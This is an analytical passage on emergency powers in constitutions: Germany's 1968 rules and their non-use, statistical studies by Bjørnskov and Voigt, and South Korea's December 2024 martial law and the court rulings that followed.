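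During internal unrest, ministers can, without a vote of parliament, take control of police and, in an extreme case, soldiers. They gain no power to make laws by decree or to detain people without trial. This limit is the sharpest difference from India in 1975, where the government could claim the full range of emergency powers on the ground of "internal disturbance". The amendment also protects strikes and other labour disputes from emergency measures, which answered the unions' main fear.

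Declaring a state of tension activates statutes that parliament has passed in calm times and left dormant. They let the government ration fuel, direct transport or assign people to essential jobs. Passing them early gives members time to debate the powers before anyone needs them. There are also two easier ways to activate these statutes. The Bundestag can activate particular ones by simple majority without declaring a state of tension, although assigning people to jobs still takes two-thirds. The government can also activate them without a prior vote, based on a NATO decision that it has approved. The Bundestag can cancel those measures afterwards by a majority of all its members.

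### Three ways to start a state of defence

The decision normally requires a two-thirds vote of the Bundestag and the Bundesrat's consent, and the federal president then publishes it. The two-thirds rule usually gives the opposition a veto, but it would not have done so in 1968, when the two governing parties held about nine-tenths of the seats. Gandhi's majority of 85% in July 1975 would also have easily met the threshold.

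If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the Joint Committee decides in its place. The committee already exists in peacetime, and Article 53a, quoted in the Bundestag's *Joint Committee*, requires the government to keep it informed of plans for a state of defence. Its Bundestag members reflect the strength of the parties and may not be ministers. Its Bundesrat members are not bound by instructions from their Land governments.

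During a state of defence the committee can also take over the work of both chambers, and scholars have criticised how it does so. The committee itself decides that the Bundestag cannot meet. It needs the same majority for this as for declaring the state of defence, so it can do both at one sitting. Since the majority must include more than half of its 48 members, the minimum is 25 votes. Besides the ban on amending the Basic Law, several limits reduce the danger:

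- The committee must establish afresh at each meeting that the Bundestag still cannot act.
- The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can repeal its laws at any time.
- Its laws expire at the latest six months after the state of defence ends.

The last route needs no vote. If an armed attack on federal territory is under way and no competent body can act at once, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment the attack began. The president announces the exact time when circumstances allow. The drafters were thinking of events such as a nuclear strike that leaves even the Joint Committee unable to meet. They limited the rule to an actual attack, so a government cannot use it just because it predicts one. Even so, someone in the executive would have to decide that an attack had begun and act on that decision before any vote. That might be much harder to judge with a cyberattack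 or a few unidentified drones than with a missile strike.

### What continues, and how it ends

The rules on continuity are a direct response to Weimar. They ban dissolving the Bundestag and protect the Constitutional Court. Under Article 115g, the Joint Committee may change the law governing the Court only as far as the Court itself agrees is necessary for it to keep functioning. The declaration of a state of defence is also open to review.

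The judges would probably use this power cautiously. Starski expects them to defer to parliament's political judgment unless it is an evident abuse, but to examine fully whether the formal conditions were met. Most rulings would also come after the event. In a real war, the Court might be unable to sit, or the government might not obey it.

Parliament can end a state of defence by simple majority, and must do so "without delay" once the conditions for it no longer exist. It has no fixed end date and needs no renewal vote. Declaring a state of defence requires a two-thirds majority, but a government can then keep it going as long as either chamber declines to end it. The Bundesrat can require the Bundestag to vote on ending it, but cannot end it alone. In India, by contrast, the elected chamber has been able to revoke an emergency by itself since 1978.

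The missing end date matters more because of the rule on elections. If the Bundestag's term runs out during a state of defence, it continues until six months after the state of defence ends. The drafters wanted to make sure there was a parliament during a war, but the rule also postpones the election automatically, whereas Gandhi's government at least had to ask parliament for an extension. If the fighting stopped and a government with a Bundestag majority prolonged the state of defence to avoid an election, the opposition's main legal remedy would be to ask the Constitutional Court to enforce the duty to end the emergency without delay. A long delay with no threat left might well count as an evident abuse.

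The amendment also gave all Germans the right, under Article 20, to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. It is hard to see how this could work as a safeguard, because the right does not apply while the courts still function and can offer a remedy. Once the courts have stopped functioning, nobody is left to protect a person who relies on it.

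### Why has nobody used it?

Hillgruber wrote in 2021 that the emergency constitution had never been used and that legal interest in it had almost died out. The crises of 1977, 2020–21 and 2025–26 help show whether it has gone unused mainly because of deterrence, because no crisis fitted it, or because it was bypassed.

On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' federation, and demanded the release of its imprisoned members. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt managed the crisis with an informal staff that included opposition leaders and had no basis in the Basic Law. The authorities cut the prisoners off from each other and from their lawyers. At first no statute specifically authorized this, so they relied on the general principle of necessity in criminal law. Much as Bauer had predicted, the written emergency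 constitution did not stop officials from claiming an unwritten power.

Parliament supplied a legal basis within weeks, in an ordinary law dated 30 September. An order isolating prisoners lapses unless a court confirms it within two weeks. Even a confirmed order expires after thirty days, though the authorities can issue another.

The 1968 rules would not have helped Schmidt. A kidnapping was not an armed attack on federal territory under Article 115a. The rules for internal unrest would have given him police and soldiers, but no authority to isolate prisoners. The government therefore had no reason to use the emergency constitution, whatever its voting rules had been.

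In March 2020 the Bundestag declared an "epidemic situation of national significance" under the Infection Protection Act, an ordinary statute. The health minister could then depart from existing laws by regulation, and the Länder closed schools and shops. A virus could not trigger a state of defence, and the Basic Law already allowed restrictions on movement to fight epidemics. Hillgruber thought the pandemic had confirmed that an emergency is in practice the hour of the executive, as Schröder had said, but not that the executive should have unlimited powers.

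From March 2021, the pandemic law also had a safeguard that the state of defence lacks. The emergency declaration lapsed unless the Bundestag renewed it every three months, and the Bundestag let it lapse in November 2021. Bypassing the emergency constitution therefore doesn't always mean weaker time limits, but it did let a simple majority start and renew the emergency, so the opposition had no veto.

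**Drones and the state of tension.** After repeated drone flights over European countries, the CDU security politician Roderich Kiesewetter called in September 2025 for a state of tension. He wanted the army to be able to counter drones immediately, over critical infrastructure as well as its own bases, according to osna.fm's *Germany Considers "State of Tension" Response to Drone Incursions*. A motion on drone defence by Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2026) cites more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights registered by the federal criminal police in 2025.

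The government chose to amend the Aviation Security Act. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) explains that soldiers could already help the Länder against drones, but not with weapons or other means of stopping them. The Bundesrat approved the change. According to the left-wing daily junge Welt, Länder can now ask the army for help without first going through the interior ministry. The paper dismissed the affair as a panic and said that nobody had traced any sighting to a foreign state. *Zwischen Luftverkehr und Gefahrenabwehr* (Thiel and Probst, 2025) describes how the federation and the Länder were also adding drone powers to their police laws.

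The Basic Law limits such laws by allowing the army to act inside Germany only where the text expressly permits it. Die Linke's *Drohnenabwehr in Deutschland* (2025) argued that using soldiers against drones required a constitutional amendment, except in national defence and clearly regulated assistance to the police. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) took a middle position based on the history of the 1968 rules. It would leave reconnaissance drones over military sites to the army and those over civilian sites to the Land police.

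The Constitutional Court has both enforced and loosened these limits, which shows that a precisely worded trigger stays narrow only as long as judges read it narrowly. In 2006 the court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. In later decisions on the same act, it accepted that a terrorist attack could count as a "grave accident", which lets soldiers help under the disaster regime.

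The drone debate offers the best support for the deterrence explanation. After the 2025 election the governing parties held 328 of the Bundestag's 630 seats. Even with the 85 Greens, they would have been seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to declare a state of tension if every member voted. They would have needed votes from Die Linke or the far-right AfD, which an ordinary statute did not require. A government would naturally prefer the statute. Still, there is no good evidence that ministers wanted a state of tension and gave it up for lack of votes. Most scholars also think a state of tension requires a probable armed attack, which drone sightings alone do not establish. The two-thirds rule therefore does not pass the test for a safeguard that held, because nobody has shown that a state of tension would otherwise have been declared.

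Ordinary legislation has also been fast enough to make the special procedures less useful. In October 2008 parliament passed the law that stabilised the financial markets in four days. Starski points out that the chambers could match the speed of the state of defence procedure by shortening their normal deadlines. The special procedure's main advantage for a government is that it lets the government impose the faster timetable on them.

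The lack of a qualifying attack is enough to explain why no government has declared a state of defence. Governments have also made little use of the milder regimes as a source of new powers. Deterrence may have played some part, but a better explanation is that governments could get what they needed from ordinary statutes and so had little reason to test the stricter rules. Some scholars object that this practice mixes emergency law with normal law, and would prefer that parliament activate dormant statutes under Article 80a. Their concern is reasonable, since the 1977 law on isolating prisoners is still in force.

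### The surveillance power that stayed in use

The 1968 amendment to Article 10 of the Basic Law has been in constant use. Article 10 protects the secrecy of letters, post and telephone calls, and the amendment allowed secret surveillance to protect the democratic order or the security of the state. The amended text, in Gesetze im Internet's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, allows a law to provide that the people affected are not told, and to replace their right to go to court with review by a body that parliament appoints.

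The Bundestag gave the statute that uses this power its second reading on 29 May 1968, the day before the final vote on the emergency constitution (Bundestag (1968)). Neither the amendment nor the statute requires a declared emergency, so a minister can order surveillance in normal times, and a small commission reviews the orders. This improved on borrowing the Allies' powers because a German body now checked each case, but it also made an emergency measure permanent.

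On 15 December 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The challengers relied on Article 79, which bars constitutional amendments from affecting human dignity or certain basic principles of the state. The majority read this ban narrowly, holding that parliament may modify such principles for good reasons as long as it does not abandon them. It also required the body reviewing surveillance to be independent and as effective as a court. The ruling did provide one important safeguard. The statute had ruled out ever telling people that they had been under surveillance, but the majority required the authorities to tell them once this would no longer endanger the surveillance's purpose.

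The three dissenting judges, Gregor Geller, Fabian von Schlabrendorff and Hans Rupp, would have struck the amendment down. They thought that secretly intruding on a person's private life and then denying that person access to a court treated the individual as a mere object of the state. They also read Article 79 as barring the gradual erosion of basic principles as well as their open abolition. The dissent has the stronger argument on access to the courts. A person who does not know about the surveillance cannot complain, so the reviewing body must protect someone it never hears from. The authorities notify that person later only when they judge it safe.

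The 1968 reform introduced both this wiretapping power, which is used daily, and the state of defence, which has never been used. A state of defence requires a two-thirds vote, while a wiretap requires only a minister's signature, and this may explain some of the difference. But intelligence agencies also use wiretaps in peacetime, whereas a state of defence is useful only in a war, so the comparison cannot show how much the voting rule contributed.

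## What do comparisons across many countries show?

France, India and Germany differ in so many ways that their histories alone cannot show how much the wording of an emergency clause matters. Since 2015 the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt have tried to find out by comparing hundreds of emergencies in more than a hundred countries. Their most consistent finding is that clauses that offer governments broader powers are associated with worse outcomes. The evidence that procedural hurdles help is weaker, and one study links a hurdle to more unlawful emergencies. These findings are correlations, and several could plausibly have arisen without the clause causing anything.

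### How a clause becomes a number

In *This time is different*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) build their Index of Emergency Powers by reading the text of each constitution and scoring it between 0 and 1 on six elements, with higher values favouring the government. Three elements concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must approve it, and how many grounds justify it. The other three concern the powers the government gains, which may include dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or seizing property and censoring the media.

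The index is the average of all six values. Bjørnskov and Voigt also average each half separately. They call the first half the "Cost" index, which is confusing because a high value means an emergency is easy to declare. "Ease score" is a clearer name for the first half, and "power score" for the second.

Article 16 of the French constitution shows how the scoring works and where it gets difficult. The values below illustrate this on a simplified scale of 0, ½ and 1, and are not Bjørnskov and Voigt's own coding. The strict reading counts only the powers the text names, while the broad reading also counts any others it would allow.

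| Element | Article 16 in 1958 | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | President, after consulting others | 1 | 1 |
| Who must approve | Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| Grounds | Several kinds of threat, but only if the authorities' work is also interrupted | ½ | ½ |
| Dissolving parliament | Forbidden for the National Assembly | 0 | 0 |
| Suspending rights | Not named; president takes the measures that circumstances demand | 0 | 1 |
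| Seizing property, censoring media | Not named | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all six | | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The ease score is 0.83 on either reading, but the power score is 0 on the strict reading and 0.67 on the broad one. De Gaulle's internment orders and bans on publications fit the broad reading, but the clause contains no explicit power to suspend rights. The vaguest clauses are therefore the hardest to score, and they may also be the most dangerous.

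A score based on a constitution's text can also overstate a safeguard. India's constitution required both houses of parliament to approve an emergency, but in 1975 Indira Gandhi's majority made that approval easy to get.

The index has no element for time limits, judicial review or who can end the emergency, which were some of the safeguards that mattered most in the three countries. Studies that use it can examine triggers, confirming votes and the extent of powers, but not whether expiry dates or courts work. In their pandemic paper, Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend clear time limits, the automatic lapse of emergency laws, and review by courts after the event. These proposals are sensible, but the paper did not test any of them statistically.

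*State of Emergency* also leaves ordinary statutes out of the index, on the ground that they don't really bind anyone because a government can change them quickly in a crisis. The index therefore contains nothing about France's *état d'urgence* or Germany's pandemic law, which those governments have used far more than their emergency clauses.

Rooney (2019) coded clauses differently in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, recording the formal rules for how institutions change during an emergency in every democracy from 1800 to 2012.

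### When do governments declare an emergency?

If emergency clauses restrain governments, a clause that is hard to trigger should lead to fewer declarations. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency*, found that governments declared emergencies after natural disasters more often when the constitution made it easier to do so. They found no such link for emergencies over political turmoil, though governments were more likely to declare these during an economic crisis.

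De Gaulle and Gandhi both declared emergencies over turmoil. After a flood, a government can often manage with ordinary powers, so needing an extra vote may be enough to deter it from declaring an emergency. A leader who fears losing office has a much stronger reason to seek that vote and may have the support to win it, as Gandhi did. This would explain the difference between the two results. But turmoil also varies more than floods do, in ways that are hard to measure, and that alone can hide a real effect.

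The same study found that countries without an emergency clause declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with one, usually under ordinary statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt treat this as a reason to keep emergency clauses. The comparison is crude because it rests on descriptive statistics and only about one constitution in ten lacks a clause. The few countries without one may be unusual in other ways.

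The Covid-19 pandemic offered a better test, because almost every country faced the same threat within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt followed 158 countries day by day in early 2020 to study what made a government declare an emergency on a given day, dropping each country from the sample once it had declared one. They controlled for income, population, hospital beds, infections and the quality of political institutions.

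The power score strongly predicted declarations. The estimate implies that a clause scoring 0.1 higher on the 0-to-1 scale more than doubled the odds of a declaration on any given day. The ease score had no clear effect overall, although one version of the analysis suggests it mattered in democracies. Hospital capacity made no measurable difference, even though many governments had said they were acting to protect hospitals.

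Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their own table contradicts the second claim, because the number of people infected was a highly significant predictor. Governments responded to the virus as well as to the powers available to them. If Bjørnskov and Voigt used natural logarithms, as is usual, a doubling of infections roughly doubled the odds.

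The first claim may be right, but there is a more innocent explanation. A health minister who wants to restrict movement has a reason to declare an emergency if the constitution then allows it, but will use the health laws if a declaration would add nothing useful. A conscientious government would therefore declare emergencies more often under a generous clause, as would a power-hungry one. We could only tell them apart by looking at what they did with the powers.

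Bjørnskov and Voigt collected 132 events directed against journalists during the pandemic, such as arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to take such steps than those that had not. Many governments restricted the media, but they did not need a declared emergency to do it.

Arrests of journalists in autocracies followed a different pattern. Among autocracies whose emergency clauses offered few powers, 16% arrested journalists, compared with 52% of those whose clauses offered many. Democracies showed no clear difference. It seems unlikely that a constitutional text held back so many autocrats. Rulers who intend to repress their critics may instead give themselves more emergency powers when they write the constitution.

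### Do broader powers save lives?

The usual argument for emergency powers is that they let a government act quickly, which prevents deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* (2021) tested this on natural disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt chose disasters because a government's policies may well provoke a riot or an insurgency but don't cause earthquakes. Their data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 and include only years in which a disaster affected at least one person in every thousand.

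The core of their model is a regression:

ln(killed) = α + β·ln(affected) + γ·(index score) + controls

The number of people affected stands in for the size of the disaster, so the coefficient γ shows whether, among disasters that affect the same number of people, more die in countries with a higher score. The controls include income, population, latitude, region, type of government and the previous year's deaths.

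γ was positive for the power score, whereas it should be negative if emergency powers save lives. The more powers a clause offered the government, the more people died, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. The ease score made no significant difference to deaths in the main results. In a further test of earthquakes, floods and similar sudden disasters, however, deaths rose more steeply with the number of people affected where an emergency was easy to declare.

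The direction of that last effect is more reliable than its size, which is uncertain. The study reports that 15% of affected people die where declaring an emergency is easiest, a far higher share than in a typical flood. But the model uses logarithms on both sides of the equation, so the figure is probably an elasticity, meaning that a disaster affecting 10% more people would kill about 1.5% more.

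Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected broader powers to be associated with more deaths. They find it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power and neglect the relief effort. They also suggest that officials with wide discretion may get in the way of private relief.

If governments caused deaths by misusing emergency powers, the effect should appear mainly where they had declared an emergency, because most of these powers are not available otherwise. When Bjørnskov and Voigt checked, they found no significant difference between disasters with and without a declaration, which makes misuse hard to accept as the explanation. They reply that clauses may shape how governments behave even in undeclared emergencies, and they note that their estimates for declared ones are imprecise. A simpler reading is that countries with high power scores tend to share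 some other trait, such as a tradition of strong presidents and weak local government, that makes disasters deadlier whether or not anyone uses the clause.

Countries also do not choose their emergency clauses at random. In an earlier conference paper, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries prone to natural disasters give their governments less discretionary power, while richer countries and those with a recent coup give more. Disaster-prone countries are also likely to have more practice at evacuation and rescue. If so, they would have both weaker emergency powers and fewer deaths in a given disaster, and the statistics would look the same even if the clauses had no effect. *Emergencies* reports no such link between exposure to disasters and the wording of clauses in its own data, so the size of this problem is unclear. Including the previous year's deaths in the model reduces the problem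 but does not remove it.

The study's results on rights are mixed. According to its summary, human rights suffer more after a disaster in countries where an emergency is easy to declare. In the detailed results, protection against torture, killing and similar abuses also fell further during serious disasters in countries whose emergency clause offered more powers. The paper is inconsistent on civil conflict. Easier declaration is linked to less conflict in its results section but to more conflict in its conclusion.

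Governments seem to do no better against terrorism. Bjørnskov and Voigt summarise two of their other studies, one covering countries with Western-style constitutions and the other mainly North Africa and the Middle East. Countries that declared an emergency after a terrorist attack went on to see more repression and more attacks. Bjørnskov and Voigt take this as a sign that emergencies are counterproductive. But a government that expects a long campaign of attacks is more likely to declare an emergency than one that believes it has faced a lone bomber, so more attacks would follow declarations even if emergency powers prevented some.

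These studies cast doubt on the assumption, usually made by people who ask for broad powers, that such powers make a government more effective. None of the studies found that benefit. They do not establish that the powers themselves kill people.

### Why would a second chamber go with more unlawful emergencies?

Bjørnskov and colleagues, who classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, found that autocracies broke their own emergency rules more often than democracies did. In a working-paper version of the study, they also found that emergencies declared over political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those declared over natural disasters.

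Emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where the constitution required a second chamber to approve the declaration, even though one would expect an extra approval to prevent abuse.

Part of the explanation may be how the researchers define "unlawful". They measure each government against its own constitution, so the same conduct can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Suppose two prime ministers each declare an emergency after winning a vote in the lower house, without consulting the upper house. If only one of their constitutions requires the upper house's approval, only that prime minister has acted unlawfully. Additional rules can therefore increase the number of violations without making governments behave any worse.

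The French emergency of 1961 shows the same effect with time limits. If Article 16 had contained a ninety-day limit, the emergency would have become unlawful in late July, even though de Gaulle's conduct would have been the same. On this reading, strict rules make existing abuse visible, which is a point in their favour.

Another, less comforting reading is that a second chamber provokes real violations. A government that controls only the lower house may expect to lose the vote in the upper one, and so skip it or carry on after losing. The same chamber might also stop other governments from declaring an emergency at all, but a study of declarations can't count the emergencies that were prevented.

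Strict rules may instead be a result of earlier abuse. Countries that have suffered under emergency rule tend to tighten their clauses afterwards, as India did in 1978. If the conditions that produced the first abuse persist, strict rules and unlawful emergencies will occur together, even if the rules don't cause the emergencies.

Knowing which rule each government broke would help. If most of the unlawful emergencies in these countries were unlawful because the government bypassed the second chamber, that would support the first two readings. If governments had instead exceeded their powers or kept emergency rule in place too long, the cause would have to lie elsewhere. Comparing conduct directly, by counting days of emergency rule or people detained, would help even more, because those figures do not depend on how strict the constitution is.

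The finding also rests on fairly few cases. In the working paper, Bjørnskov and colleagues report it for the 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, and describe it as a difference between countries with two chambers and countries with one. The published version refers instead to the requirement that a second chamber approve an emergency. The two descriptions differ because many countries have a second chamber with no say over emergencies.

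*Emergencies* cites an older result of the same kind, a 2004 study by Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe that found more human rights abuses where emergency clauses constrained the executive more tightly. The definition of "unlawful" can't explain this result, because Keith and Poe measured abuses, not breaches of the constitution. The result fits better with the idea that troubled countries adopt strict rules. But Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments repressed less where the constitution had any emergency clause, so even the early studies did not agree.

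The working paper also reports more unlawful emergencies where the constitution allows an emergency on more grounds. This finding is more informative because the definition of "unlawful" alone should have led to fewer violations in these countries, since a longer list of grounds ought to make it easier for a government to stay within the law.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, similarly found that governments in countries with more permissive emergency clauses were more likely to act unlawfully during the pandemic. This is some evidence that loose rules encourage governments to ignore the limits that remain, although these countries may again differ in other ways.

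The 2026 study also reversed one of the earlier results. During the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and the risk was higher in countries with a stronger rule of law. Respect for law is unlikely to have caused the violations. Democracies with strong courts and a free press may produce more evidence of violations, through lawsuits, judgments and investigative reports. Their emergency rules may also have been a poor fit for a virus, for example because the constitution listed war and insurrection as triggers but not disease.

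The evidence on how well governments were restrained in the pandemic is similarly ambiguous. *The Bound Executive*, a paper by the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, argued that legislatures, courts and local governments had constrained national leaders in many countries. Bjørnskov and Voigt replied that dozens of lawsuits against a government also show how often it tried to exceed its powers. Both can be true, because a court can correct a violation only after one has occurred. A count of violations is therefore weak evidence about whether the safeguards are good.

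The second-chamber result is a reason for drafters of emergency laws to consider what happens if the government ignores the required vote, not a reason to leave out the second chamber. For instance, a law could make the powers lapse automatically unless the chamber approves them by a certain day, and deny legal protection to officials who use them afterwards.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

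Most of Bjørnskov and Voigt's work concerns what emergency clauses say. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney instead studied what happens to democracies during an emergency. They examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

The study measured democratic erosion using ratings from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks more than 3,000 experts to assess countries. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy had declined substantially or broken down. The study also accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

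The 75% is a relative increase. If four democracies in a hundred would otherwise have started to decline in a given year, seven would under an emergency, so most would still be unharmed. The first version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59% for the same number of democracies and the same period, so the estimate depends a good deal on choices made in the analysis.

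The main difficulty is working out whether emergencies cause democratic decline. The first version's title compares an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness as well as a danger in itself, and Lührmann and Rooney wrote that emergencies may be a symptom of a democracy that is already seriously ill. A leader who has decided to dismantle democratic institutions will find an emergency useful, and that decision then causes both the emergency and the decline. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they cite Venezuela in 1999, where Hugo Chávez and the constitutional assembly declared a legislative emergency that allowed them to rewrite the constitution. That emergency was one of the steps by which democracy declined, so it is hard to treat it as a separate cause.

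Democracy scores can also reflect the emergency measures themselves, which guarantees some correlation between emergencies and lower scores. Any expert rating India in 1975, for example, would have marked it down for the censorship and arrests that were part of the emergency.

A third event can also cause both a state of emergency and democratic decline. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorist attacks might weaken democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If so, a country could declare an emergency after an attack, and its democracy could then weaken for reasons that have little to do with the emergency.

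Lührmann and Rooney also report that democracy eventually collapsed in 86% of cases where an emergency coincided with a significant decline in democracy. This figure covers only countries that were already declining. To judge how much the emergency contributed, we would need to compare it with the collapse rate among declining democracies that had no emergency.

The theory behind their work is still persuasive. An emergency gives a leader more power and a respectable reason for having it, and a successor may be reluctant to give that power back. *State of Emergency* supports this with its finding that countries took longer to return to their previous level of freedom after an emergency if the clause had offered the government more power. Here too, countries with such clauses may recover slowly for other reasons.

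Emergencies do not always do lasting damage to democracy. Early in the pandemic, V-Dem forecast that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic backsliding and 34 at medium risk, but it judged the emergency measures in another 47 unlikely to threaten democratic standards in the long run. A declaration is better treated as a warning sign, and how serious it is depends on who declares the emergency and what they already intended.

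### Emergencies that nobody declares

Studies that count declarations miss governments that bypass their emergency clause. An International Law Association committee on human rights in emergencies examined state practice over three decades and found that states use emergency measures in more and more situations, with or without a formal declaration. The Israel Democracy Institute says the many presidential orders issued in India under Narendra Modi amount to undeclared rule by decree. None of these orders needed a declaration under Article 352, so a count of national declarations would not include them.

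The pandemic paper is one of the few attempts to measure this kind of bypass. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored how far each constitution lets the president or the government make law by decree in normal times, then compared the share of countries that had declared an emergency. The table splits countries at the median on both measures.

| Powers gained by declaring | Decree powers in normal times | Democracies that declared | Autocracies that declared |
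|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Weak | 79% | 18% |
| Few | Strong | 41% | 45% |
| Many | Weak | 79% | 57% |
| Many | Strong | 60% | 20% |

Democracies with strong decree powers declared emergencies less often, whether their emergency clause was generous or restrictive. Argentina's president, for example, issued some fifty emergency decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Autocracies with generous clauses showed the same pattern, but those with restrictive clauses declared emergencies more often when decree powers were strong. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency, and the figures for democracies support this conclusion.

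The first and third rows also complicate their main result. Among democracies with weak decree powers, the same share declared an emergency whether the clause offered many powers or few. These governments may have declared emergencies because they had no other way to act quickly, rather than because the emergency powers were attractive.

If governments use decrees as a substitute for declaring emergencies, tightening only the emergency clause may push them towards decrees, which often have weaker safeguards. A researcher counting declarations would then find fewer emergencies and might conclude that the stricter clause had worked, even though the government was using much the same powers as before.

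## Which safeguards have stopped a government in recent emergencies?

Individual cases in which a government resisted or controlled a check are better evidence than averages over hundreds of emergencies, which can't show whether a particular vote or judgment changed what a government did. South Korea's parliament ended martial law in December 2024 about six hours after the president declared it, and Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down an economic emergency in April 2026. Time limits have a much poorer record. El Salvador's legislature has extended a 30-day emergency 57 times, and American presidents renew their own emergencies every year.

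### South Korea: a vote that ended martial law

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. The cabinet must review the declaration and the president must notify the National Assembly, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. No vote is needed to declare martial law, but the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members (at least 151) asks.

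A general appointed as martial law commander can take measures on arrests, searches, speech, the press and public meetings, and has authority over administrative and judicial matters, but the legislature is not listed.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared South Korea's first martial law in 45 years when there was no war and the opposition controlled the Assembly. International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that analysts saw the declaration as a response to the Assembly's failure to pass his budgets. Yoon himself accused opposition members of working for North Korea's benefit.

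| Time, 3–4 December 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10.40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls an emergency session. Its leader, Lee Jae-myung, urges members to go to the Assembly, and the leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, also calls for an end to martial law |
| 11 p.m. | Martial law takes effect. The first decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
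| 1.01 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law |
| 1.12 a.m. | Soldiers have withdrawn from one of the gates, and about 2,000 citizens are outside the main one |
| 4.27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
| 4.30 a.m. | The cabinet approves the lifting |

The times come from Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law. The newspaper *To Vima* puts the cabinet's approval about half an hour later.

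The government used the two hours and 38 minutes before the Assembly voted to try to prevent the vote. It sent more than 1,700 troops to the Assembly and to Election Commission offices. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who led the special forces into the Assembly, later said that his superiors had ordered him to stop more than 150 members from gathering. Human Rights Watch (2024) contrasts this with Yoon's claim that he never meant to prevent the vote. The figure supports the colonel's account, because lifting martial law required 151 members.

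Members had to break through a blockade of soldiers and police to reach the chamber. Rising and Kim (2024), in *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*, describe citizens streaming into the streets after the broadcast. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The events fit that explanation, since 190 members met and voted while armed troops were in the building, and the soldiers began leaving soon afterwards. Poor planning may also have left gaps in the cordon, so it is hard to say how much reluctance contributed.

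The vote meets the test for a safeguard that worked, since the troops withdrew after it and Yoon cited it when he backed down. But he took almost three and a half hours to do so, and until then it was unclear whether he would comply. The result also depended on which parties held the seats. Only 18 of the 190 members who voted came from Yoon's party, and the other 172 were enough to carry the vote without them. If his party had held a majority, the outcome would have depended on how many of its members were willing to defy him.

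### What the Korean courts did afterwards

The cabinet's review of the declaration did not restrain Yoon. He called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several of them, including the prime minister, have testified that he only told them what he had decided. He called nine others too late or not at all. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that the court upheld a seven-year sentence against him on 9 July 2026. The judges found that he had violated the cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsified the proclamation to hide this, and used the presidential security service to resist arrest.

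The Assembly had impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024 with 204 votes, four more than it needed, according to JURIST's *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motion against President Yoon Suk-yeol* (2024). Yoon defended his declaration of martial law as a "legitimate act of governance", an idea close to the French act of government. The Constitutional Court reviewed the declaration anyway and found that it had lacked legal grounds and that Yoon had not followed the required procedure.

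In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed. In the latest ruling, on 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court cut his sentence for covertly sending drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, from 30 years to 23. Prosecutors said he ordered the flights around October 2024 to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). His former defence minister also received 23 years.

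The drone case shows a weakness in even a narrow trigger. A clause that requires armed conflict keeps a president from declaring an emergency over a budget dispute, but it also gives an unscrupulous president a reason to start a conflict. North Korea did not respond with an attack, so Yoon had to declare martial law without one. If it had attacked, the Assembly would have found it much harder to vote against him.

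Martial law had ended before any court could act, so none of these judgments shortened it. Their value is as a deterrent to later presidents and to the officers who would have to carry out their orders.

### El Salvador: a vote that never says no

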